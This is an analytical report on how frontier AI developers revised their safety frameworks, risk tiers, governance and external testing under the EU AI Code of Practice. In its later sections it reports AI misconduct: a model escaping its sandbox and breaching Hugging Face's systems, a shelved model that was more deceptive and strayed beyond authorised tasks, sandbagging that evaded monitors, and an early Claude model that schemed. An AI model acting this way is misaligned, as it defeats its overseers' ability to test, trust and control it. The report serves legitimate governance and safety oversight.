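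The three companies did worst on risk modelling, the step in which a developer works out how a model could lead to harm. All three wrote that they did it, but none of their frameworks specified the methods, listed the scenarios or contained a complete risk model. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, did include scenarios, so its written framework was closer to the Code on this point than those of the leading companies that signed. The signatories may have had scenarios that they didn't publish, and the Code does not require them to publish the full set.

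The companies also differed in how they looked for unforeseen dangers. Google DeepMind promised to keep assessing whether other areas could produce severe harm, and Meta held workshops with experts to find new catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic's policy had no procedure for identifying new types of risk before a release, although the Institute noted that the company's adversarial testing and bug bounties could reveal some. The open-ended part of Commitment 2 ought to fill this gap.

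### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI published its new twenty-page *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, about nine weeks before the AI Office could begin enforcing the Act. The document is both the framework that California's frontier AI law requires and the "publicly available summary" of OpenAI's Code framework. OpenAI must therefore have a fuller version that it has not published. If the company met the Code's deadlines, that version is older than the published document, because OpenAI released several major models between August 2025 and May 2026.

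OpenAI's wording is unusually direct evidence of the Code's influence. Its definitions of cyber offence and weapons risk follow the Code's appendix almost word for word. Its definition of loss of control begins with the Code's phrase about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, then continues with language from the Californian law. OpenAI also names the European Commission among the bodies whose feedback may inform its risk assessments, whereas the Preparedness Framework mentioned only the US government and its partners.

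The substance changed less than the wording, and how much it changed varied by risk. For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, the new framework has three tiers. The upper two restate the Preparedness Framework's "High" and "Critical" thresholds in nearly the same terms, and the lowest covers models below those thresholds.

OpenAI has moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its group of research categories and into a category that names them, but it has not given them their own tier. It explains that much of the relevant information is classified and that an attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It will keep researching these threats and talking to national security bodies about how to assess them. This position is reasonable but very close to OpenAI's previous one.

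OpenAI added the most on loss of control. The Preparedness Framework's only thresholds in this area were for AI self-improvement. The new framework has three tiers based on both a model's autonomy and its ability to deceive. At the second tier, a model can do the work of an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, even when someone monitors its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

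OpenAI's public text has gaps when compared with Measure 1.1. OpenAI gives no estimate of when its models might reach higher tiers, and it does not match particular safeguards to each tier. It says it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, while the Code requires them at trigger points that the company has described and justified. The full version may contain all this, since the Code lets companies remove sensitive material from the summary. A company would understandably prefer to keep forecasts of its future models from competitors.

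When OpenAI announced its new framework, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's separate policy and compliance document

Anthropic had made the same split five months earlier, in December 2025, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than revising its Responsible Scaling Policy to fit the Code. In July 2025, when it announced that it would sign the Code, it had described the mandatory frameworks as building on that policy. Anthropic explained in the launch post that the new framework would serve California's law "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and reflect the company's view of best practice, even where that differed from the rules.

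Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026. Version 2.2 had tied required safeguards to thresholds, while the new version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the company's specific goals are now in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than "hard commitments". But the company must now publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances.

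Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite:

- It had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time slower laboratory studies had finished.
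- Governments had acted on AI safety more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.
- The safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build alone.

None of these reasons comes from the Code. Anthropic cites the Code as one of the old policy's successes, an example of company practice shaping regulation, and says it meets such requirements through public documents including the Frontier Compliance Framework. So a signatory substantially rewrote its main safety policy, loosened some of its commitments, and dealt with the Code in a separate document. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Code now governs that policy's contents.

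The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, thought it better on balance for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Commitment 1 should limit how far the Code's signatories can do so, because they still need a framework that satisfies the AI Office.

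Anthropic's list of versions shows four more revisions of the policy by July 2026, the latest being 3.4. The April revisions clarified the threshold for automated AI research and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's published reasons suggest that these edits came from readers' questions and the company's experience with the policy.

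By July 2026, Anthropic's two documents covered different risks. According to Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Frontier Compliance Framework covered all four of the Code's risks, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation, for which the voluntary policy had no thresholds. Anthropic also studies cybersecurity risks outside that policy.

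### One risk followed through: harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the best single test of the Code's effect on written policy, because the drafters kept it on the mandatory list against the industry's wishes. California's law, which otherwise overlaps with much of the Code, does not list it as a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories and graded models on it. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, three months before the Code was ready, and said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, such as its rules on political campaigning and its investigations of people who misuse its products for influence operations. It brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026.

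Manipulation returned to OpenAI's framework in a limited form. OpenAI defines the risk with the Code's phrase about strategic distortion of human behaviour and gives election interference and influence operations as examples. The framework has tiers for the other three risks, but for manipulation it has only a short paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI also writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The Code requires both tiers and an estimate for manipulation. Unless the confidential version of the framework is much further along than the public one, OpenAI was not meeting either requirement in May 2026.

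OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may be a better way to deal with manipulation than testing before release. The argument has some merit, because an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a laboratory test of one conversation doesn't capture. A company that monitors how people use its model can find the campaign itself. But the Code already requires monitoring after release in addition to evaluations. Its definition of manipulation also stresses persuasion over several turns of conversation, which a developer can test before release. OpenAI had a scale for persuasion in 2023, so it would struggle to argue that the subject is too new to grade.

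Google DeepMind was the first developer to change its framework, and its public changes were the most extensive. Version 3.0 of the framework added a threshold for manipulation seven weeks after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, at a scale that would cause severe harm.

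When Anthropic introduced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the framework covered cyber offence, weapons, and sabotage and loss of control. In July 2026, ten days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Anthropic described it as covering the same risks plus harmful manipulation. The simplest explanation is that the company first wrote the framework for California and then extended it for the EU. But the framework may have covered manipulation from the start, and the launch post, which was about the Californian law, may have left it out.

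| Developer | When the Code was published | A year later | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped from the tracked risks in April 2025 | Named as a systemic risk, with no public tiers | Separate compliance document |
| Anthropic | Considered, but left out of the commitments | Covered | Separate compliance document |
| Google DeepMind | No threshold | Has a threshold | Main company framework |

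The evidence that the Code caused this change is fairly strong. Three competitors with different views of the risk all added manipulation to their frameworks within a year of a rule that required it. One had removed it shortly before, and another had decided that nobody understood it well enough. The legal requirement is also a much better explanation for why OpenAI added a category it admitted it did not yet know how to assess. More persuasive models could explain why companies worried more about manipulation, but not why OpenAI made that decision.

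Google DeepMind is the least certain case. It acted early and expanded its treatment of misalignment in the same revision, so manipulation may have been part of a wider overhaul it would have carried out anyway.

### Whether a compliance document changes the policy staff follow

Google DeepMind covers manipulation in the same framework as other risks, so there is little question about which document guides its work. At OpenAI and Anthropic, there are good reasons to think the older policy still guides most of the work.

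Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy its "internal guidebook" and gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of it. The company also puts serious work into meeting the policy's requirements. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on misalignment alone. OpenAI's legal function oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, although safety staff can propose them. The framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how the company governs deployment decisions.

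There are good reasons to keep two documents. Lawyers want stable definitions that match the statute, while safety researchers want to change a threshold when they learn it does not work. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power, so it can apply to models the law does not cover. If either company had merged its two documents, the resulting policy might have included only what the law required.

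Still, a signatory that does not follow its Code framework is breaking the Code, because Measure 1.2 requires the company to carry out what it has written, and the annual reassessment must record any failure to do so. In its Code framework, OpenAI promises a yearly assessment and a remediation plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the Code. It assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of its Irish subsidiary and commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. These promises also apply to manipulation, but without tiers it is difficult to see how OpenAI would establish that the risk had exceeded that level.

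The compliance documents may matter most when a company wants to weaken its safety commitments. In its December post, Anthropic argued that putting voluntary practices into law stops companies from quietly abandoning them as models improve or competition grows. Two months later, it relaxed parts of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, though it did so openly and explained why. Anthropic can change that policy whenever it likes. If it changes its Code framework, it has to send the AI Office the new version and an explanation within five business days, and the new version still has to meet Commitment 1.

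## Deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and who decides

OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable risk depends on how the company decides what is acceptable. Commitment 4 of the Code sets out a procedure for that decision, and Commitment 8 divides responsibility for it within the company. Before the Code existed, the leading developers already tied releases to thresholds. The Code mostly adds requirements for the step between a test result and a decision. A company now has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is and leave a margin for error, although it still chooses how much risk to accept.

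### From a scenario to a decision

Under Commitment 3, the company first models each risk, building on the scenarios it has written for that risk. It combines its test results with information from elsewhere, such as incident records, expert interviews and the capabilities of other companies' models. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

In the text of the Code that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a company can express its risk estimate as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix of likelihood against impact, or percentages and sums in euros. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts to work towards a standard for risk tiers, preferred numbers where feasible because they make the link between a dangerous capability and the expected harm clearer. It pointed to nuclear safety and aviation as models. However, those industries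 have decades of failure data, and nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks, so many of the numbers will be expert guesses.

Under Measure 4.1, at least one of the company's risk tiers must be above the level the model has reached. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models improve after testing, and users find ways around safeguards.

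Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

1. The company defines its cyber tiers by the share of 50 realistic hacking tasks that a model completes. Tier 1 is below 30 percent, Tier 2 is 30 to 60 percent and Tier 3 is above 60 percent. It will release a Tier 3 model only if the model adds less than €15 million a year to the expected damage from cyberattacks.
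2. Heron completes 27 tasks, or 54 percent, which is Tier 2.
3. The testers think a skilled attacker with better tools could get another 10 percentage points out of the model. The company adds these as a margin and treats Heron as Tier 3.
4. The company models a scenario in which criminals attack hospitals. It expects 20 serious attempts a year, each costing €50 million if it succeeds. The chance of success is 5 percent without Heron and 8 percent with it. Expected damage rises from €50 million to €80 million, so Heron without safeguards adds €30 million.
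5. The company expects its safeguards to prevent two-thirds of the added damage, leaving €10 million. In a more cautious estimate they prevent only one-third, leaving €20 million, which is over the limit.
6. The company therefore restricts Heron to vetted security firms and repeats the assessment. Even in the cautious estimate, the safeguards now prevent 70 percent of the added damage. That leaves €9 million, and the company can go ahead.

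The result in step 5 depends on a single assumption. If the company had assumed that its safeguards would prevent just over half of the damage in the cautious case, it could have released Heron to everyone. A company can still choose convenient assumptions under the Code, but it must defend them in its Model Report. The report must justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, give details of the safety margin and describe the conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold.

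The €15 million limit is also the company's own choice. Because it applies to average damage, it can allow a small chance of a disaster. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a €10 billion attack adds only €10 million to expected damage, which is under the limit. A sensible company would set a separate limit for the worst outcomes.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory can develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and assess it again. It must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

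CSET argues that because companies set their criteria in advance, they cannot adjust their tolerance for risk as a release approaches. That is slightly too strong, since a company can revise its Code framework at any time, though it must tell the AI Office why.

### What the company frameworks already did

Like the three leading signatories, Meta tied release to capability thresholds in its 2025 framework. Under its scheme, the simplest of the four, Meta could release a model it rated "moderate" risk, would not release one it rated "high" and would stop developing one it rated "critical".

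The four companies described most of their thresholds in words. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly mapped its thresholds to particular test results. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons. It kept a more detailed list of worrying capabilities but shared it only with selected organisations. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, so it requires more than the public versions of these policies contained.

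xAI did use numbers. In its August 2025 framework, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but they measure how a model chooses to respond and not what it is able to do. The Institute also found that they had no link to specific threat scenarios or safeguards. A company can count such tendencies towards a tier under the Code, but it still has to define the tier by capability.

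The frameworks did less to estimate risk itself, a gap that AI Frontiers had pointed out. OpenAI went somewhat further than most. When it updated its framework in April 2025, it said its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of staff, would assess the risk remaining after safeguards and recommend whether to deploy. Meta also assessed this residual risk. Neither company stated its thresholds as a probability of harm.

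In May 2026, OpenAI promised to estimate the severity and probability of every mandatory risk except manipulation. This is a real change in its written method, but without the estimates or the limit OpenAI compares them with, outsiders can't tell whether the new method leads to different decisions.

As a safety margin, OpenAI's Code framework treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and treats a model as over a threshold if the company cannot rule out that it is. Anthropic had applied the same rule to Claude Opus 4 two months before the Code came out.

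### If a competitor releases first

Several developers had kept the option to relax their safeguards if competitors were less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allowed this only if OpenAI first confirmed that a rival had released a system with weaker safeguards, publicly acknowledged that it was lowering its own requirements, and judged that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also had to remain more protective than the rival.

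In a similar footnote to version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards because its own contribution to the danger would be small, and that it would then urge the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind warned more vaguely that its measures might depend on what others did. Meta built a comparison with others into its thresholds, which depended on whether a model could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A rival's release could therefore move an unchanged Meta model below the threshold.

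A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already use one company's model to break into hospitals, a second company that withholds an equally capable model may protect few people while losing customers to the careless firm. But every company can reason this way, and each release then helps to justify the next. A second dangerous model may also reach people who could not get the first, or remain available after the first developer withdraws its model.

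The Code neither contains a competitor clause nor expressly forbids one. Measure 4.2 concerns the risks "stemming from the model", and a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own model safer. A company can still take rivals' models into account when it estimates risk. The Code lists analyses of other models on the market as a source of information, and its definitions of weapons and cyber risk refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry". A new model lowers those barriers less if attackers already have a similar one.

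If a rival's model had already raised the hospital attackers' chance of success from 5 to 7 percent, Heron would add only one percentage point, or €10 million a year, and would stay within the company's limit without any safeguards.

Other parts of the Code count against such a lenient reading. A signatory can skip some duties for a model as safe as a "safe reference model", but only if it knows the reference model in detail and has no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks unacceptable. A rival's poorly protected model would therefore not qualify as a reference. The security commitment also explicitly exempts a model less capable than one that anyone can download, while Commitment 4 has no such exemption.

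The Code is best read as letting a signatory count a rival's release when it estimates risk, but not treat that release as enough reason to weaken its safeguards. OpenAI's clause might be consistent with this reading because it includes a condition about overall risk. Anthropic's footnote is harder to reconcile with the Code because it described Anthropic going ahead while asking the government to reduce the total risk to an acceptable level.

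OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a competitor clause, but the public version of its Code framework does not. Both frameworks apply, so even if OpenAI invoked the clause, it would still have to show the AI Office that the risk was acceptable. The Code therefore makes it harder for OpenAI to abandon its promise on this point, although OpenAI has never publicly used the clause.

### Who makes the decision

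Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs. Oversight, the job of the board or a similar body, means supervising the whole process. Ownership means managing the risks day to day. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and checking their work. Assurance means telling the board whether the process is adequate.

The division resembles the "three lines of defence" used in other industries, which the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends for AI developers. In that scheme the research team is the first line, a risk management team is the second and internal audit is the third. The risk managers and auditors report to the board, so the head of research cannot filter what directors hear.

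Anthropic and OpenAI already had people doing parts of these jobs, as the Future of Life Institute's comparison of their 2025 policies shows:

| Job | Who the Code suggests | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or independent body | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership |
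| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products | Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar | Audits of security only | Audits of security only |

The row on support and monitoring does not show the biggest difference. The Code presumes that a company has met Measure 8.1 if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk is not also responsible for research or products. When the Code came out, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, was also its chief science officer. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations, which the company's leaders could reject. Neither arrangement fits the Code's suggested structure neatly, but neither necessarily breaches the Code, because a company can meet the measure in other ways.

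Google DeepMind divided the work of deciding whether a risk is acceptable among several internal councils. Meta left the decision to a leadership team it did not identify. xAI assigned owners to individual risks but named no oversight body. It also wrote in its framework that the expected benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, sets out how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It analyses the measure's wording, context and purpose, compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies priorities and a detailed checklist. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*. Proportionality favours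 lighter arrangements where the risks or the company are smaller. *Effet utile* means reading a rule so that it has a practical effect, which should count against a company that only hands out new job titles.

The report appeared nearly three months after enforcement began, so it cannot have influenced how developers organised themselves before then. It may influence what they do next, since companies now have a checklist that the AI Office could compare them against.

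One earlier change, the oversight role that OpenAI gave the board of its Irish subsidiary, clearly does come from EU law. A subsidiary's board is an odd choice to supervise decisions that the parent company's leaders make in the United States. Under the Preparedness Framework, the main board's safety committee could reverse a decision, but OpenAI's public Code framework does not give the Irish board that power. The arrangement gives the regulator someone to hold responsible, but it is weak evidence that anyone new can stop a release.

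Commitment 8 also requires developers to give the people with these jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to have a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of such a culture include anonymous staff surveys and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's anonymous reporting channels predate the Code, as does OpenAI's policy for raising concerns. The Institute found neither reporting channels nor protection from retaliation in Google DeepMind's framework, although a company the size of Google may cover these elsewhere.

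### Whether the Code has changed a release

The best-documented decisions to slow down or hold back a model are OpenAI's, made in the two months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

That month, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after a model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where developers test it.

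On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced stronger safeguards for Astra's release.

In this sequence, OpenAI tested the model, allowed for uncertainty and added safeguards, which looks a lot like the process in Commitment 4. But OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework already called for development to halt at the Critical level until suitable safeguards were in place, and OpenAI explained its assessment of Astra in terms of that framework. The incidents and the older policy are enough to account for what OpenAI did.

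The Code may still affect how OpenAI handles Astra's successors. In OpenAI's public Code framework, Critical corresponds to Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest tier. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a tier for a model at Critical, unless its confidential version already has one. OpenAI also had its own reasons to revise the scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, noted that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. Axios reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching those thresholds.

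The most obvious test case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, explained that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

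None of these reasons refers to the Code or the AI Act. The behaviour does fall under the Code's definition of loss of control, and if OpenAI judged the risk unacceptable, the Code would also have barred the release. But OpenAI's public tiers for loss of control describe a model's ability to deceive people and act alone. The reported problem was how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved, so OpenAI is unlikely to have based the decision on those tiers.

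The events of August offer a simpler explanation. On the day the shelving became public, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. This requirement would go further than the Code, which requires a full risk assessment before release but allows lighter checks during development. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

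EU rules could have influenced OpenAI's decision in ways that were not made public. To release GPT-6.1 Astra in Europe, OpenAI would have had to explain to a regulator that could fine it why the risks of a more deceptive model were acceptable. Evidence of this influence might be an internal document citing the Code, an objection from the AI Office, or a plan to release the model in the United States but not in Europe. The reported reasons for the decision include no such evidence.

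## Testing models and letting outsiders test them

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests went badly. The Code has detailed rules for such tests and also requires people outside the company to test the model. The outside testing requirement departed further from the companies' own frameworks, which let developers decide when to bring outsiders in.

Outside testing has changed a lot since July 2025, though mostly in ways the Code did not call for. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators into their offices to examine internal systems, which goes beyond anything in the safety chapter. But when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, one of the external evaluators had spent only three days testing it, compared with the four weeks or so suggested in the Code.

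### What the Code requires of a test

A signatory must evaluate its model for every systemic risk it has identified. Measure 3.2, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, lets the signatory choose the methods. Its examples include question sets, simulations, adversarial testing and human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help than without it. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers might find behaviour nobody predicted.

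Appendix 3 requires test results to be accurate within the test itself, so very small samples and questions the model saw in training count against them. The results must also be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them.

The most demanding rules are about elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. A model might fail a hacking task because it can't hack, because its safety training made it refuse, because the testers gave it poor tools, or because it recognised the test and deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Only the first explanation is reassuring, so the Code requires testers to match the skill of the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios and to give the model the kind of tools it will have in real products. Testers might also allow it more computing time, write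 better prompts or retrain it. If the company relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it has to test how well they withstand attack.

Leading developers do at least some of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 flexible computing limits in its cyber tests and reported results over five attempts for some weapons tests.

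Newer models are making the rules on elicitation harder to satisfy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag without being caught by monitors built to detect it, at least when OpenAI instructed it to. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art techniques" against deception during tests, but a company could use the best techniques available and still not know whether the model was behaving differently because it was being tested.

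These standards apply to the full assessment before release and to any further full assessment done because the case for accepting the model's risks has materially weakened. They do not apply to the lighter tests in between.

### When outsiders have to test a model

The AI Act requires adversarial testing but does not require the testers to be independent. The Code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text no longer mentions the AI Office as a tester. It requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk, with two exceptions.

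The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, which must either have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The new model must not:

- open up a materially different way for the harm to happen;
- score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
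- differ in any other known way that would materially raise the risk.

If Google released a cheaper, weaker version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available before July 2025, it could probably skip external evaluation of the new model, even though nobody ever assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro under the Code. This is lenient on small models, but it will rarely exempt a flagship, because flagships usually score higher than anything the company has released before.

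The second exception is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator but fails to appoint one. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. If it still finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to use this exception for weapons or cyberattacks, because established evaluators in both fields have already tested frontier models. The exception is more plausible for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI says its own methods are still at an early stage.

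An external evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. A fee does not necessarily create dependence, but a large shareholder would be hard to count as independent. For example, Microsoft's red team tested GPT-5 when Microsoft was one of OpenAI's biggest investors.

The company must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. It may not store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate length of time for most risks and methods.

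The rules on access are vaguer. Depending on what is "appropriate", evaluators might get the model's chain of thought, its internal calculations, or a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels to make this more precise:

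| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought or with safeguards switched off | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal signals and retrain the model on chosen data | A significant jump in capability |
| White-box | Examine and alter the model's internal workings in full | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

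The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and the three levels of access are meant to correspond to these. Deeper access makes testers more likely to find a hidden ability, but it also exposes more of the company's secrets. The Code doesn't require the AI Office to adopt this scale, but without something like it, a company can offer black-box access and call it appropriate.

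### Monitoring and outside research after release

Measure 3.5 requires a signatory to keep gathering information about a model while it is on the market. The company might run bug bounties, collect reports from users, or search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. If the company also runs its own product on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it has to monitor the model there too.

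The measure also gives outside researchers a way in. Unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one, the company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- that version's chain of thought, if it has one;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

The company chooses the researchers, but it must publish suitable criteria for assessing their applications. It may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find, as long as they respect limits such as not misusing private data. It cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days outside exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the risk.

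These are much better terms than evaluators usually get before a release. Evaluators who tested GPT-5 before its release, for example, had signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The 30-day limit does not apply to pre-release testing.

Applying does not seem to have become the usual way for outside evaluators to get access to models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues wrote in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) that external evaluations typically happen when companies opt in to them or commission and pay for them. In both cases, the company controls the terms. The paper focuses on the United States, so it may leave out European arrangements, but most of the companies it describes are signatories to the Code.

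### Outside testing before the Code

Outside testing was well established by July 2025, at least at Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic did further work on the model before releasing it.

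Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) has the most detailed comparison of the access evaluators received. OpenAI had nine outside groups test GPT-5, including METR, Apollo, both government institutes and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. Some evaluators had a helpful-only version, and the longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. GPT-5 came out five days after the AI Act's duties began to apply, but most of the testing took place before the duties applied, so it belongs with the baseline.

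Google gave at least one outside evaluator between three and five weeks of access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with the safety filters off. But Google did not name its evaluators, and its own staff rated the severity of the evaluators' findings and wrote the reports.

Anthropic allowed the least time. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, had about a week.

Outside evaluators had at most black-box access to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose. Even a helpful-only model or one without filters counts as black-box, because the evaluator can't see inside it. None of the nine groups that tested GPT-5 was assigned harmful manipulation, which the Code now requires outsiders to test.

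The Code's rule on evaluators' data was close to what the companies already did. Anthropic used settings that stopped it from keeping the data, Google did not log evaluators' tests, and OpenAI would switch off storage on request where technically feasible.

### What changed after August 2025

| Model | External evaluators | Access before release | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Included Apollo | About a week for Sonnet 4 | Anthropic published a summary, including Apollo's warning |
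| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mid-2025 | Not named | Black-box with filters off; longest access three to five weeks | Google wrote the reports |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Nine groups | Some had a helpful-only version; longest access two to three weeks | METR published its full report; OpenAI had the final say over the system card |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK institute and Apollo | Early versions of the model; about a week | Anthropic published its own summary; evaluators could publish after company review |
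| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Included UK institute, Apollo and Gray Swan | Apollo had three days, two of them with fast access and a visible chain of thought | OpenAI published key findings, including unfavourable ones |

The times in the table are not strictly comparable. The figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show the longest time any evaluator had, while the figure for Astra covers only Apollo, and other evaluators may have had longer.

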